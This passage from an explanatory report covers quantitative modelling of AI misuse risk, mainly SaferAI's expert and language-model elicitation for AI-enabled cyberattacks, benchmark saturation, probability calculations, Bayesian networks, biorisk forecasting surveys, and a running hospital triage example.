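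| Indicator | What it involves | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Running a standard set of tasks, usually automatically | Cheap, and comparable across models | The tasks may only loosely resemble the real activity |
| Red-teaming | Experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour | Can expose weaknesses that a standard test would miss | Takes skilled labour, and the results soon go out of date |
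| Uplift study | Comparing people's performance with and without the AI system | Measures the effect of access directly | Slow and expensive, and the results apply to one model |
| Incident reports | Collecting cases in which AI contributed to real harm | Concern events that actually happened | Scarce, and may reveal little about newer models |

Different kinds of evidence inform a probability in different ways. If doctors acting as a red team find five ways to make the triage assistant miss a heart attack, the group knows the failure is possible and can ask the vendor to fix it. But the group can't estimate the error rate for ordinary patients by dividing five by the number of attempts, because the doctors were trying to make the assistant fail.

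An uplift study comes closest to measuring the quantity a risk model needs. For the hospital group, it might compare nurses who use the assistant with nurses who don't, on the same cases. Such a study may be impossible for the gravest misuse risks. SaferAI's researchers point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a government's best hackers attack a defence contractor with and without AI.

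Incident reports describe real harm, but an analyst also needs to know how many uses caused no harm and how many incidents went unreported. There is little guidance on collecting such data. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on incident monitoring and field studies.

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks mainly because they are cheap and widely available. In early 2026 NIST sought comments on a draft guide to running them, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), offered findings from research on the reliability of AI agents. SaferAI asked experts what each level of benchmark performance would mean in practice, because it judged the links between a model's capabilities and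 real harm too complex for a formula that converts scores into risk.

### The IDEA protocol

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench tests whether a model can detect, exploit or patch real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark covers skills such as deceiving employees or negotiating a ransom.

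To link scores on these benchmarks to the real world, the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts. They followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate, with reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and reasons with the help of a facilitator.
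3. Estimate: each expert gives a second and final estimate in private.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the final estimates.

The first private round keeps a confident speaker from swaying everyone's first estimates, and the second lets experts change their minds without having to agree in public. In both rounds, experts give four numbers for each question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between those limits. Experts choose their own confidence level because earlier research on the protocol found that this reduces overconfidence.

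The hospital group could use the same procedure for the faulty update, which it cannot test in advance. It might ask engineers and emergency doctors how many of the vendor's next 100 updates would make triage noticeably worse at all ten sites. Because this question is precise, they can answer and debate it more easily than whether the risk is "low".

SaferAI studied one scenario, in which a gang of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company through its public web application and demands a ransom. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. The experts started from estimates for a world without useful AI, which SaferAI had compiled from past attacks and asked another expert to review. To test such reviews, SaferAI separately sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having secretly altered three of them and their supporting reasons. The reviewer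 objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and estimates that assumed no useful AI.

The nine experts then estimated ten risk factors, including the number of gangs, the attacks each gang attempts per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage, for each of five hypothetical models of increasing skill. SaferAI defined each model by the hardest benchmark task it could solve more than nine times out of ten, and told the experts to assume that it could also solve every easier task but would usually fail at anything harder. Each expert made 50 estimates, gave a range and reasons for each, and went through them all twice. Murray and colleagues estimated that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work.

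The discussion between the two rounds, led by skilled forecasters, shows why it is hard to translate a model's hacking score into a number of attacks. Some experts argued that a lack of technical skill is not what keeps new gangs out of the ransomware business. LockBit, a criminal group that rents out its software, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which a better model would not help them pay. Others expected newcomers to work independently with old, freely available code. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is excellent at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

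In the final step, SaferAI fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks, it used the PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the fitted lower and upper limits. For example, a hypothetical expert with a best guess of 200 attacks and fitted limits of 100 and 900 would contribute a mean of 300, which is higher than the best guess because the expert sees more room for error on the high side.

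SaferAI then combined the nine sets of distributions with equal weight. It kept each expert's answers together, so it never paired one expert's high estimate of the number of gangs with another's low estimate of the damage. The combined distribution became wider where the experts disagreed, which averaging their nine best guesses would have hidden.

### How well the experts knew their own limits

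Experts who know they might be wrong should give wide ranges. To see whether they did, Murray and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of that expert's best guesses from the group's average. The correlation is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the most unusual guesses and 0 if the two are unrelated. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts widened their ranges when they departed from the group, while others were about as sure of their unusual answers as of their conventional ones.

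This is evidence about how well the experts judge their own knowledge only if the group's average is reasonably close to the truth. An expert who is confidently right while the other eight are wrong would score badly, and the researchers acknowledge that all nine could be far off. Questions with known answers would be a better test. SaferAI gave the experts simple calibration exercises as practice but did not use the results to weight their estimates.

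A few answers were plainly odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for all five skill levels. With only nine participants, one careless answer can noticeably shift a result.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of attacks has no upper limit. The hospital group should expect something similar. Its experts may roughly agree on the chance that a nurse will catch an error but differ several-fold on how many patients a faulty update would harm.

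### Language models as estimators

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce estimates for eight more scenarios, because repeating the exercise with people would have taken months. It prompted the model to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as a professional who tests companies' defences by attacking them. A human expert then checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

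SaferAI also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where it could compare them with the nine human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Gaps like this compound because a risk model multiplies the number of gangs by the attacks per gang and the damage per attack. If the simulated experts put each of those three at half the human figure, their total would be one eighth as large. In the full ransomware calculation, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk from AI were in places more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

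The model had other weaknesses as an estimator. It sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable attacker, although its instructions said that this attacker could do everything the less capable one could. The estimates from its five simulated specialists varied less than the human experts' estimates, perhaps because the same model produced all five from different descriptions. A second round of estimates made little difference. The human experts' combined distribution also had a longer tail of very high losses at higher levels of AI capability, as one would expect for systems nobody has seen, but the model's did not.

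Murray and colleagues had no real outcomes to compare the estimates with, so their results don't prove that the human experts were right and the model wrong. But an organisation that used the model's lower estimates for quantities would need a reason to trust them over those of nine specialists. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

### When every model gets full marks

SaferAI's mapping starts from a model's benchmark results, and this step involves a good deal of approximation. In the *BountyBench* tests, the agent best at detecting flaws used OpenAI's o3 model and solved five tasks. SaferAI had ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. It added the ranks to get 113, found that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved two of those 14 and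 three much harder tasks, with up to three attempts at each task.

The experts' estimates for that skill level therefore describe a model whose abilities follow a neater pattern than the real model's. NIST also found that, on one science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. This is another reason to doubt difficulty rankings such as Cybench's, which is based on how quickly the fastest human team solved each puzzle.

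A more serious problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. SaferAI's rules exclude saturated benchmarks, and Cybench has become saturated since the study. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and in October 2025 SaferAI put the best performance at roughly half. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's published test results, reports that the model solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran in 2026, each at the first attempt, and that Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the most advanced models.

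*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agents detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and patched 90%, with up to three attempts. Scores for the leading models of late 2026 do not appear to be public, and Stanford AIMS Lab's database page, *BountyBench*, covers only ten agents. Today's models would almost certainly detect far more than 12.5% of the flaws. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done before.

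Anyone who applies SaferAI's mapping to a current model therefore has one input at its maximum and another that is more than a year out of date. The hardest Cybench task in the mapping ranks 38th of 42, and the experts' highest estimates describe a model that can solve it but usually fails at harder ones, not a model that solves them all. The top estimate might still serve as a rough minimum, since the human experts generally expected more risk from more capable models, but only if, as SaferAI assumed, criminals can get unrestricted access to the model and defenders have not improved. The mapping would also assign the same Cybench-based estimates to every later model, however capable.

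A benchmark also cannot show differences above its ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. If both models are close to the maximum on those tests, equal scores are only weak evidence that they are equally capable. The UK AI Security Institute has a similar problem when it estimates the length of hacking task that a model can reliably complete. A chart in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows that the ranges around these estimates become very wide for models that have saturated the institute's tasks.

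Developers and testing companies have responded with harder benchmarks. Anthropic's later safety reports include newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the testing laboratory Irregular released another in June 2026. These may soon become too easy as well. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's annual AI Index as saying that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

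The experts answered questions about particular tasks, so their estimates don't carry over to a new benchmark. SaferAI could repeat the elicitation with a newer benchmark, but if that takes months, the best models may saturate it before the results are ready. Language models could produce new estimates much faster, though their totals differed most from the human ones at high levels of capability. NIST's mixed models estimate both the difficulty of questions and the underlying ability of the AI models that answer them, so they could in principle place old and new benchmarks on a common scale if enough AI models had taken both. Experts would still have to estimate how many more attacks and how much more damage a higher level of ability would bring, and SaferAI's nine experts disagreed most on those estimates.

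## Modelling the path from an AI system to a harm

To turn separate estimates into an estimate of harm, an analyst chooses a risk scenario, which is one specified chain of events leading from a cause to a harm, and breaks it into factors that people can estimate one at a time. SaferAI uses four factors for attacks by criminals or spies:

annual risk = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × loss per success

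The result is an expected loss per year. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies in a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues start from 10 gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these numbers gives $102 million a year across all victims.

Estimating each factor separately makes the total easier to check. On these figures, each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before expenses. The researchers find this plausible for criminals in Russia, where they assume a cybersecurity professional earns about $30,000. If the figure had been $2,000 per member, few people would bother with ransomware, so at least one of the factors would have to be wrong.

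In the invented hospital example, outsiders try to steal patient records through the triage assistant 10 times a year. They get a working login in 20% of attempts. Of those who log in, 10% reach the patient database, and 5% of those who reach it copy the records before security staff stop them.

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 leaks a year

This works out to about a 1% chance of a leak each year. If a leak would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. These figures are illustrative. The 10 attempts combine the first two factors, and could come from five gangs that each try twice.

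The 0.01 figure is the average number of leaks per year, which is close to the probability of at least one leak only when it is small. If the login were the group's only defence, the same calculation would give 10 × 0.2 = 2 leaks a year, which can't be a probability. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

### Required steps and alternative routes

When an attacker has to complete every step, the probabilities multiply:

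P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.1 in the hospital example is the chance that an attacker who has already logged in reaches the database, and such attackers are probably more skilled than average.

Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and have success rates of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09 at the three steps, while the other half have rates of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The average rates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the same as before. But a skilled attacker completes all three steps with a probability of about 0.0058 and an unskilled one almost never does, so the overall average is about 0.0029. Ten attempts a year would then give about a 3% annual chance of a leak. The 1% estimate is correct only if the group's experts estimated the success rate at each later step for attackers who had completed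 the earlier ones.

When any one of several routes is enough, the analyst works out the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from one. If the routes are independent:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose attackers can log in either by tricking an employee into revealing a password, which works 15% of the time, or by exploiting unpatched software, which works 6% of the time. If they try both, their chance of getting in is 1 − 0.85 × 0.94, or about 0.2, as in the example. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.21, because it double-counts the cases where both routes work. The error is small here, but for routes that work 60% and 70% of the time, the sum would be an impossible 130%, while the formula gives 88%.

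Murray and colleagues have another rule for attackers who can try only one route. If half of them chose each route, their chance of getting in would be the average of the two routes' success rates, 10.5%, and the risk of a leak would be about half as large.

The group can use these rules to compare defences. Halving the probability of any required step halves the risk, but closing one of several routes may reduce it much less. Fully patching the software, for example, would reduce the chance of a successful login only from 20% to 15%.

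### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

In a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. The leak goes at the top. Below it, an AND gate joins the three steps that attackers must complete, and below the login step, an OR gate joins the stolen password and the unpatched software.

In an event tree, the analyst starts with an initial event and works forwards. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, the number the hospital group would face in a century. In 800 of them, the attackers never log in. In 180, they log in but don't reach the database. In 19, they reach it but security staff stop them, and in one, they steal the records. The tree also shows 199 break-ins without a leak, or about two a year. These will take up staff time that the $500,000 estimate leaves out.

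A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The hospital group could add a variable for the attacker's skill, with arrows to all three steps. For the skilled and unskilled attackers described above, the network would give the 3% answer without a manual correction for skill.

The group could also update the network with new evidence. Suppose security staff discover that an intruder has logged in. Skilled attackers are nine times as likely to get that far (0.36 against 0.04), so the chance that this intruder is skilled rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that the intruder will steal the records is then about 1.5%, three times the 0.5% from multiplying the average rates for the two remaining steps.

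Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, call this reasoning from effects to causes "diagnostic". Their University of California, Berkeley report recommends Bayesian networks for AI risk partly because analysts can revise them as evidence arrives, which is harder with a fault tree's fixed structure.

SaferAI's networks are simpler than this example. A benchmark score feeds into each factor that AI might change, so a more capable model can raise several of them at once. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded. These estimates are enough to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can't be used to calculate every probability, such as how likely one step is given that another has succeeded.

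### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

The hospital group doesn't know any of its inputs exactly. Suppose the number of attempts and the three probabilities are each equally likely to be half or one and a half times the estimate, independently. This gives 16 possible combinations.

| Combinations (of 16) | Annual chance of a leak | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | $31,000 |
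| 4 | 0.19% | $94,000 |
| 6 | 0.56% | $281,000 |
| 4 | 1.69% | $844,000 |
| 1 | 5.06% | $2.5 million |

The average is still 1%, but 11 of the 16 combinations are below it because the few high results pull it up. This average assumes that the four inputs vary independently. If they were all high together or all low together, the average would be 2.6%.

Real inputs can take any value within a range, so nobody can list every combination. For its ransomware scenario, SaferAI instead used Monte Carlo simulation, which drew 100,000 random sets of inputs and multiplied the inputs within each set to produce a distribution of losses.

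The distribution shows how uncertain the researchers are about the average annual loss, not how losses vary from year to year. The hospital group might be confident that its average annual loss is between $31,000 and $2.5 million, but in any given year it would almost certainly lose either nothing or $50 million.

### The part that AI adds

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk the model adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses this as the difference between two products:

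added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. If a new model let attackers make 20 attempts a year on the hospital group and raised their chance of success from 0.001 to 0.003, the expected loss would rise from $500,000 to $3 million, so the model would add $2.5 million.

Dividing this increase between the two changes is harder. The extra attempts alone would add $500,000 and the higher success rate alone would add $1 million. The remaining $1 million arises only because both changes happen together. Murray and colleagues divide the whole increase using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The risk has risen sixfold because attempts doubled and the success rate tripled, so they assign log 2 ÷ log 6, or 39%, of the increase to the extra attempts and 61% to the higher success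 rate.

This calculation assumes that all attackers can use the model. If safeguards kept it from 60% of them, the added harm would be about $1 million. The original $500,000 would remain, since attackers without the model could carry on as before.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

SaferAI's method has six steps: choose the scenarios, break them into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as benchmarks, estimate how AI changes each factor, and combine the results.

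To choose scenarios, the researchers listed types of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, along with types of target and methods of attack. They went through the possible combinations with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had often happened before, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. Because of this last exclusion, the nine scenarios are a poor guide to how often AI increases cyber risk.

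The researchers estimated the risk without AI mainly from data from before criminals widely used AI. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics. In the ransomware scenario, for example, they estimated a 65% chance that attackers with high-level access could spread through the victim's network, and an 80% chance that attackers who reached the file-encryption stage would complete it.

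The data behind these estimates is often weak, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims may hide attacks. To estimate the average ransom, SaferAI started with a survey figure of $106,000 for companies of the relevant size. In an earlier survey of ransom demands, the mean was about five times the median. SaferAI guessed that its figure understated the mean by the same factor, so it multiplied the figure by about five. It then assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gave $165,000 per successful attack.

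If $106,000 was already the mean, the ransom estimate should be $32,000. But this would reduce the total loss per attack by only 16%, because most of that loss is the $650,000 recovery cost. Readers can find the doubtful assumption and see how little it affects the result because SaferAI published more than the $102 million total.

SaferAI then estimated the effect of AI at two levels of capability: the best that AI systems could do in late 2025, and full marks on both of its benchmarks. At least eight of the nine sets of results use the language model estimates described in the previous section. The table shows the direction of change at the late-2025 level.

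| Attacker | Attack | Chance of success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Up | Up, by the largest factor |
| One to three criminals | Data theft using purchased passwords | Not up | Up |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up | Up |
| Ten-person gang | Flooding a company's online services with traffic | Up | Up |
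| Ten-person gang | Ransomware against a smaller company | Up | Up |
| Ten-person gang | Ransomware against a large company | Up | Down |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Up | Up |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Up | Up |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Not up | Down |

Total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but no single factor explained most of the increase in all of them. For instance, the total risk from password-based data theft rose even though each attack was no more likely to succeed, partly because the number of attacks increased greatly. The number of attempts per attacker was not the biggest factor in any scenario. The simulated experts thought infrastructure and the danger of arrest would still limit attackers.

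For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million a year at the late-2025 level, with a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. At full marks on the benchmarks, it was $196 million a year, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The leading models of 2026 are probably closer to this higher level.

SaferAI compares the mean with AI to the mean without it, and finds an increase. The small gap between the $103 million figure and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made almost no difference, because $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose mean is much higher, while $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses.

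The two decreases may be due at least partly to the ranges the simulated experts gave, and not only to their argument that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. These ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline matches the earlier PERT example, with a best guess of 200 attacks, limits of 100 and 900, and a mean of 300. If a simulated expert then gives a best guess of 220, with limits of 150 and 290, the mean falls by more than a quarter, to 220, even though the best guess has risen. The same problem could have made some of the seven increases too small.

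SaferAI included both smaller and larger targets for ransomware and sabotage to see whether AI would help attackers move on to better-defended victims. The ransomware models showed no clear shift of this kind: the number of gangs attacking smaller companies rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. In the sabotage models, the number of groups attacking major electricity companies grew relative to the number attacking regional ones, but successful attacks on the major companies grew more slowly than those on regional ones.

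Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. This is reasonable when the differences are large, though the two decreases show that even the direction of a result can depend on how an estimator draws its ranges.

### Company losses, broad bands and phishing

Banks and other companies have estimated cyber losses in a similar way for years. A widely used method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), multiplies how often a loss occurs by how much it costs. The frequency depends on how often attackers act and how likely they are to get past the defences. The cost includes direct losses, such as repairs, and secondary ones, such as fines and lawsuits.

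The hospital group's leak estimate is essentially a FAIR calculation, with 10 attempts, a 0.001 chance of success and a $50 million loss. FAIR covers losses to one organisation, so it counts harm to patients only to the extent that the group pays for it. SaferAI's totals cover every victim in a scenario, which is closer to what an AI developer or regulator needs.

Jack Jones, the architect of FAIR, told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy, according to *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says*. For the hospital group, an estimate of "between $31,000 and $2.5 million a year" is imprecise but may well be accurate, whereas a precise estimate of $503,218 would almost certainly be wrong.

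Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that engineers use for nuclear reactors, to AI. They look for hazards in a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it is able to do in its surroundings, then trace paths from those hazards to harm. As Murray and colleagues describe it, their formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario has three factors:

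P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

They use broad bands that span orders of magnitude, so assessors don't have to defend an exact probability. Once a developer has shown that a model has the capability, the first factor is 1 and the product depends only on the other two. If each of those is known only to within a factor of ten, their product could vary by a factor of 100. SaferAI splits the last factor into many smaller steps, which takes much more work but makes it easier to see where the uncertainty comes from. Murray and colleagues also worry that the broader method could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

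Jackson and colleagues apply Bayesian networks to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get people to reveal information or take some other harmful action. They propose variables such as how convincing a message is, who sends it, what share of messages the defences detect and how quickly defenders adapt. The case study mainly demonstrates how to choose such variables and find evidence for them.

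Evidence on phishing shows why attack and defence belong in the same model. In one experiment, an automated AI system researched its targets and got 54% of them to click on a link, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones. If a filter with that detection rate checked every message, about 1.5% of the AI-written ones would get through and be clicked on. This assumes that the messages the filter misses are no more convincing than the others, which may well be false. A Bayesian network can avoid this assumption by modelling how a message's persuasiveness relates to how hard it is to detect.

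Other evidence is harder to use. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. Attributing all of this growth to AI could exaggerate AI's effect, because some of it may have other causes. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may overstate threats to increase demand for their products.

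They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically requires established historical data. This overstates the difference, since SaferAI runs Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network, using distributions fitted to experts' judgments. The shortage of data affects both methods, and neither can correct a poor estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest a useful test for any such model, which is to give it the data available before a known incident and see whether it predicts what happened.

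### Asking experts for the answer directly

One critic of SaferAI's approach argues that experts might give better answers if researchers described an AI system to them and asked how much damage it would cause in a year, because multiplying fixed factors leaves out how people react. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Attackers may also run out of easy targets, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. Experts can account for all this when they estimate the total, even if they couldn't put it into an equation.

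The critic also thinks that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. Nine experts might agree on the chance of each step in an attack but disagree widely about the annual damage. If so, they disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model that uses only their estimates for each step would not show this disagreement, because its designers chose how the steps combine.

SaferAI's researchers accept part of the criticism. Their models hold defences fixed, although the researchers ask experts how AI would change the number of attackers. They reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that when asked for a total, each expert may imagine a different scenario. The researchers cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, but concede that these may not apply to AI. A single total also doesn't help a company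 decide which step of an attack to defend against. The researchers would like to use both methods and check one against the other.

The best-known direct estimates concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. It asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

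The researchers also used the survey to estimate how much safeguards would reduce the risk, without modelling how the safeguards work. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models were also protected against attempts to bypass their safeguards and companies that sell synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders.

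Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. This large error in timing doesn't show that the experts' 1.5% estimate was also wrong. However, anyone using 0.3% as the current risk would have been relying on outdated assumptions about AI's capabilities.

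In a later survey with its own panel, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the AI models of mid-2025. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

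| Forecasters | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The virologists made the largest errors, though only 17 virologists took part. This is a concern for SaferAI's method, which depends on specialists answering similarly narrow questions. An expert panel that overestimated one step fivefold would inflate the whole product by the same factor.

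The direct forecasts have the opposite problem of barely changing in response to the evidence. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 30 left their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak unchanged, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. There are good reasons for a small change, since the trial tested models that are now well out of date and the forecast included laboratory accidents that have nothing to do with AI. But the survey doesn't show how much weight each forecaster gave to such reasons.

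The forecasters also disagreed widely about the total risk. Before the trial results came out, a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. The range narrowed noticeably after the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts, although this could reflect social pressure as well as better information.

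The hospital group could combine the two approaches with little extra work by asking its experts for the annual chance of a leak before showing them the 1% result. If most of them said 5%, they might be thinking of a route that the model leaves out, such as a leak by an employee who already has database access and doesn't need to steal a login.

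## Combining several risks into one total

NIST defines residual risk as a sum in Manage 1.4, so the hospital group has to know which of its figures it can meaningfully add before it calculates its residual risk.

Expected losses can be added if they are in the same unit and cover the same period, even when the risks are closely related. On the earlier figures, the group expects about two break-ins and 0.01 leaks a year. If each break-in takes $50,000 of staff time to clean up (another illustrative figure), break-ins cost $100,000 a year on average. Adding the $500,000 for leaks gives $600,000. This total is correct even though every leak starts with a break-in. It would be too high only if the $50 million cost of a leak already included the clean-up, because the group would then count the clean-up twice.

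A sum also leaves out every scenario nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, so adding up the nine results would not give the total for AI-enabled cybercrime. To compare such models with a limit on all cyber risk, the researchers suggest working out how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then converting the overall limit into one for that scenario's model.

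Most other figures do not add up:

- **Ordinal ratings** show only order, so their totals can depend on which numbers serve as labels.
- **Most likely outcomes** can hide a risk completely. If 100 independent risks each have a 1% chance of occurring, the most likely outcome for each is that nothing happens, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will occur.
- **Worst cases** add up to a loss that happens only if everything goes wrong together. Values at risk, which a later section covers, have a related problem.

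Adding the worst case for each of the group's ten sites gives ten failed sites, which could be practically impossible or as likely as a failure at one site.

### Ten sites and one update

Suppose an update to the triage assistant has a 1% chance of failing at each site. The table shows three ways the ten sites' failures could be related. In the middle column, about half of each site's risk comes from a fault in the vendor's model, which would affect every site, and half from local problems, such as a badly configured computer. The figures are illustrative.

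| | Independent failures | Half local, half shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The shared model causes trouble about a tenth as often, but when it fails, all ten sites fail together. Ambulances then can't take patients to the other sites, as they can when only one fails. A manager who looked only at how often something goes wrong would miss this difference and prefer the shared model.

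The expected harm can therefore differ even when the expected number of failures is the same. Suppose a failure at one site delays 20 patients, while a failure at all ten delays 1,000. The group should then expect about two delayed patients per update if failures are independent (0.1 × 20), and ten if the sites share a model (0.01 × 1,000). The group can still add the expected losses at the ten sites, but it can't estimate the loss at one site without knowing what is happening at the others.

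The group can also reduce the dependence by installing each update at one site a week before the rest. Any fault that appeared within that week would then affect only that site.

### Shared causes and copulas

If analysts know why several things might fail together, they can add the cause to a Bayesian network as a parent variable, like the attacker's skill in the leak example. For the update, the parent is whether the vendor's model is faulty. The group then needs to estimate the chance that the model is faulty (0.5% in the middle column of the table), the chance that a site fails if it is (100%), and the chance that a site fails if it isn't (0.5%).

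On those figures, a failure at one site in the network raises the chance of a failure at each of the other nine from 1% to about 50%, so staff at those sites should stop using the assistant until they know the cause.

If every site had its own two failure rates, the group would need 21 estimates. Without any assumption about causes, it would need 1,023. Ten sites that can each work or fail have 1,024 possible combinations, and because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the last one can be calculated from the others.

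When analysts can't identify the cause, they can use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas for quantities such as costs and delays. The method rests on Sklar's theorem:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

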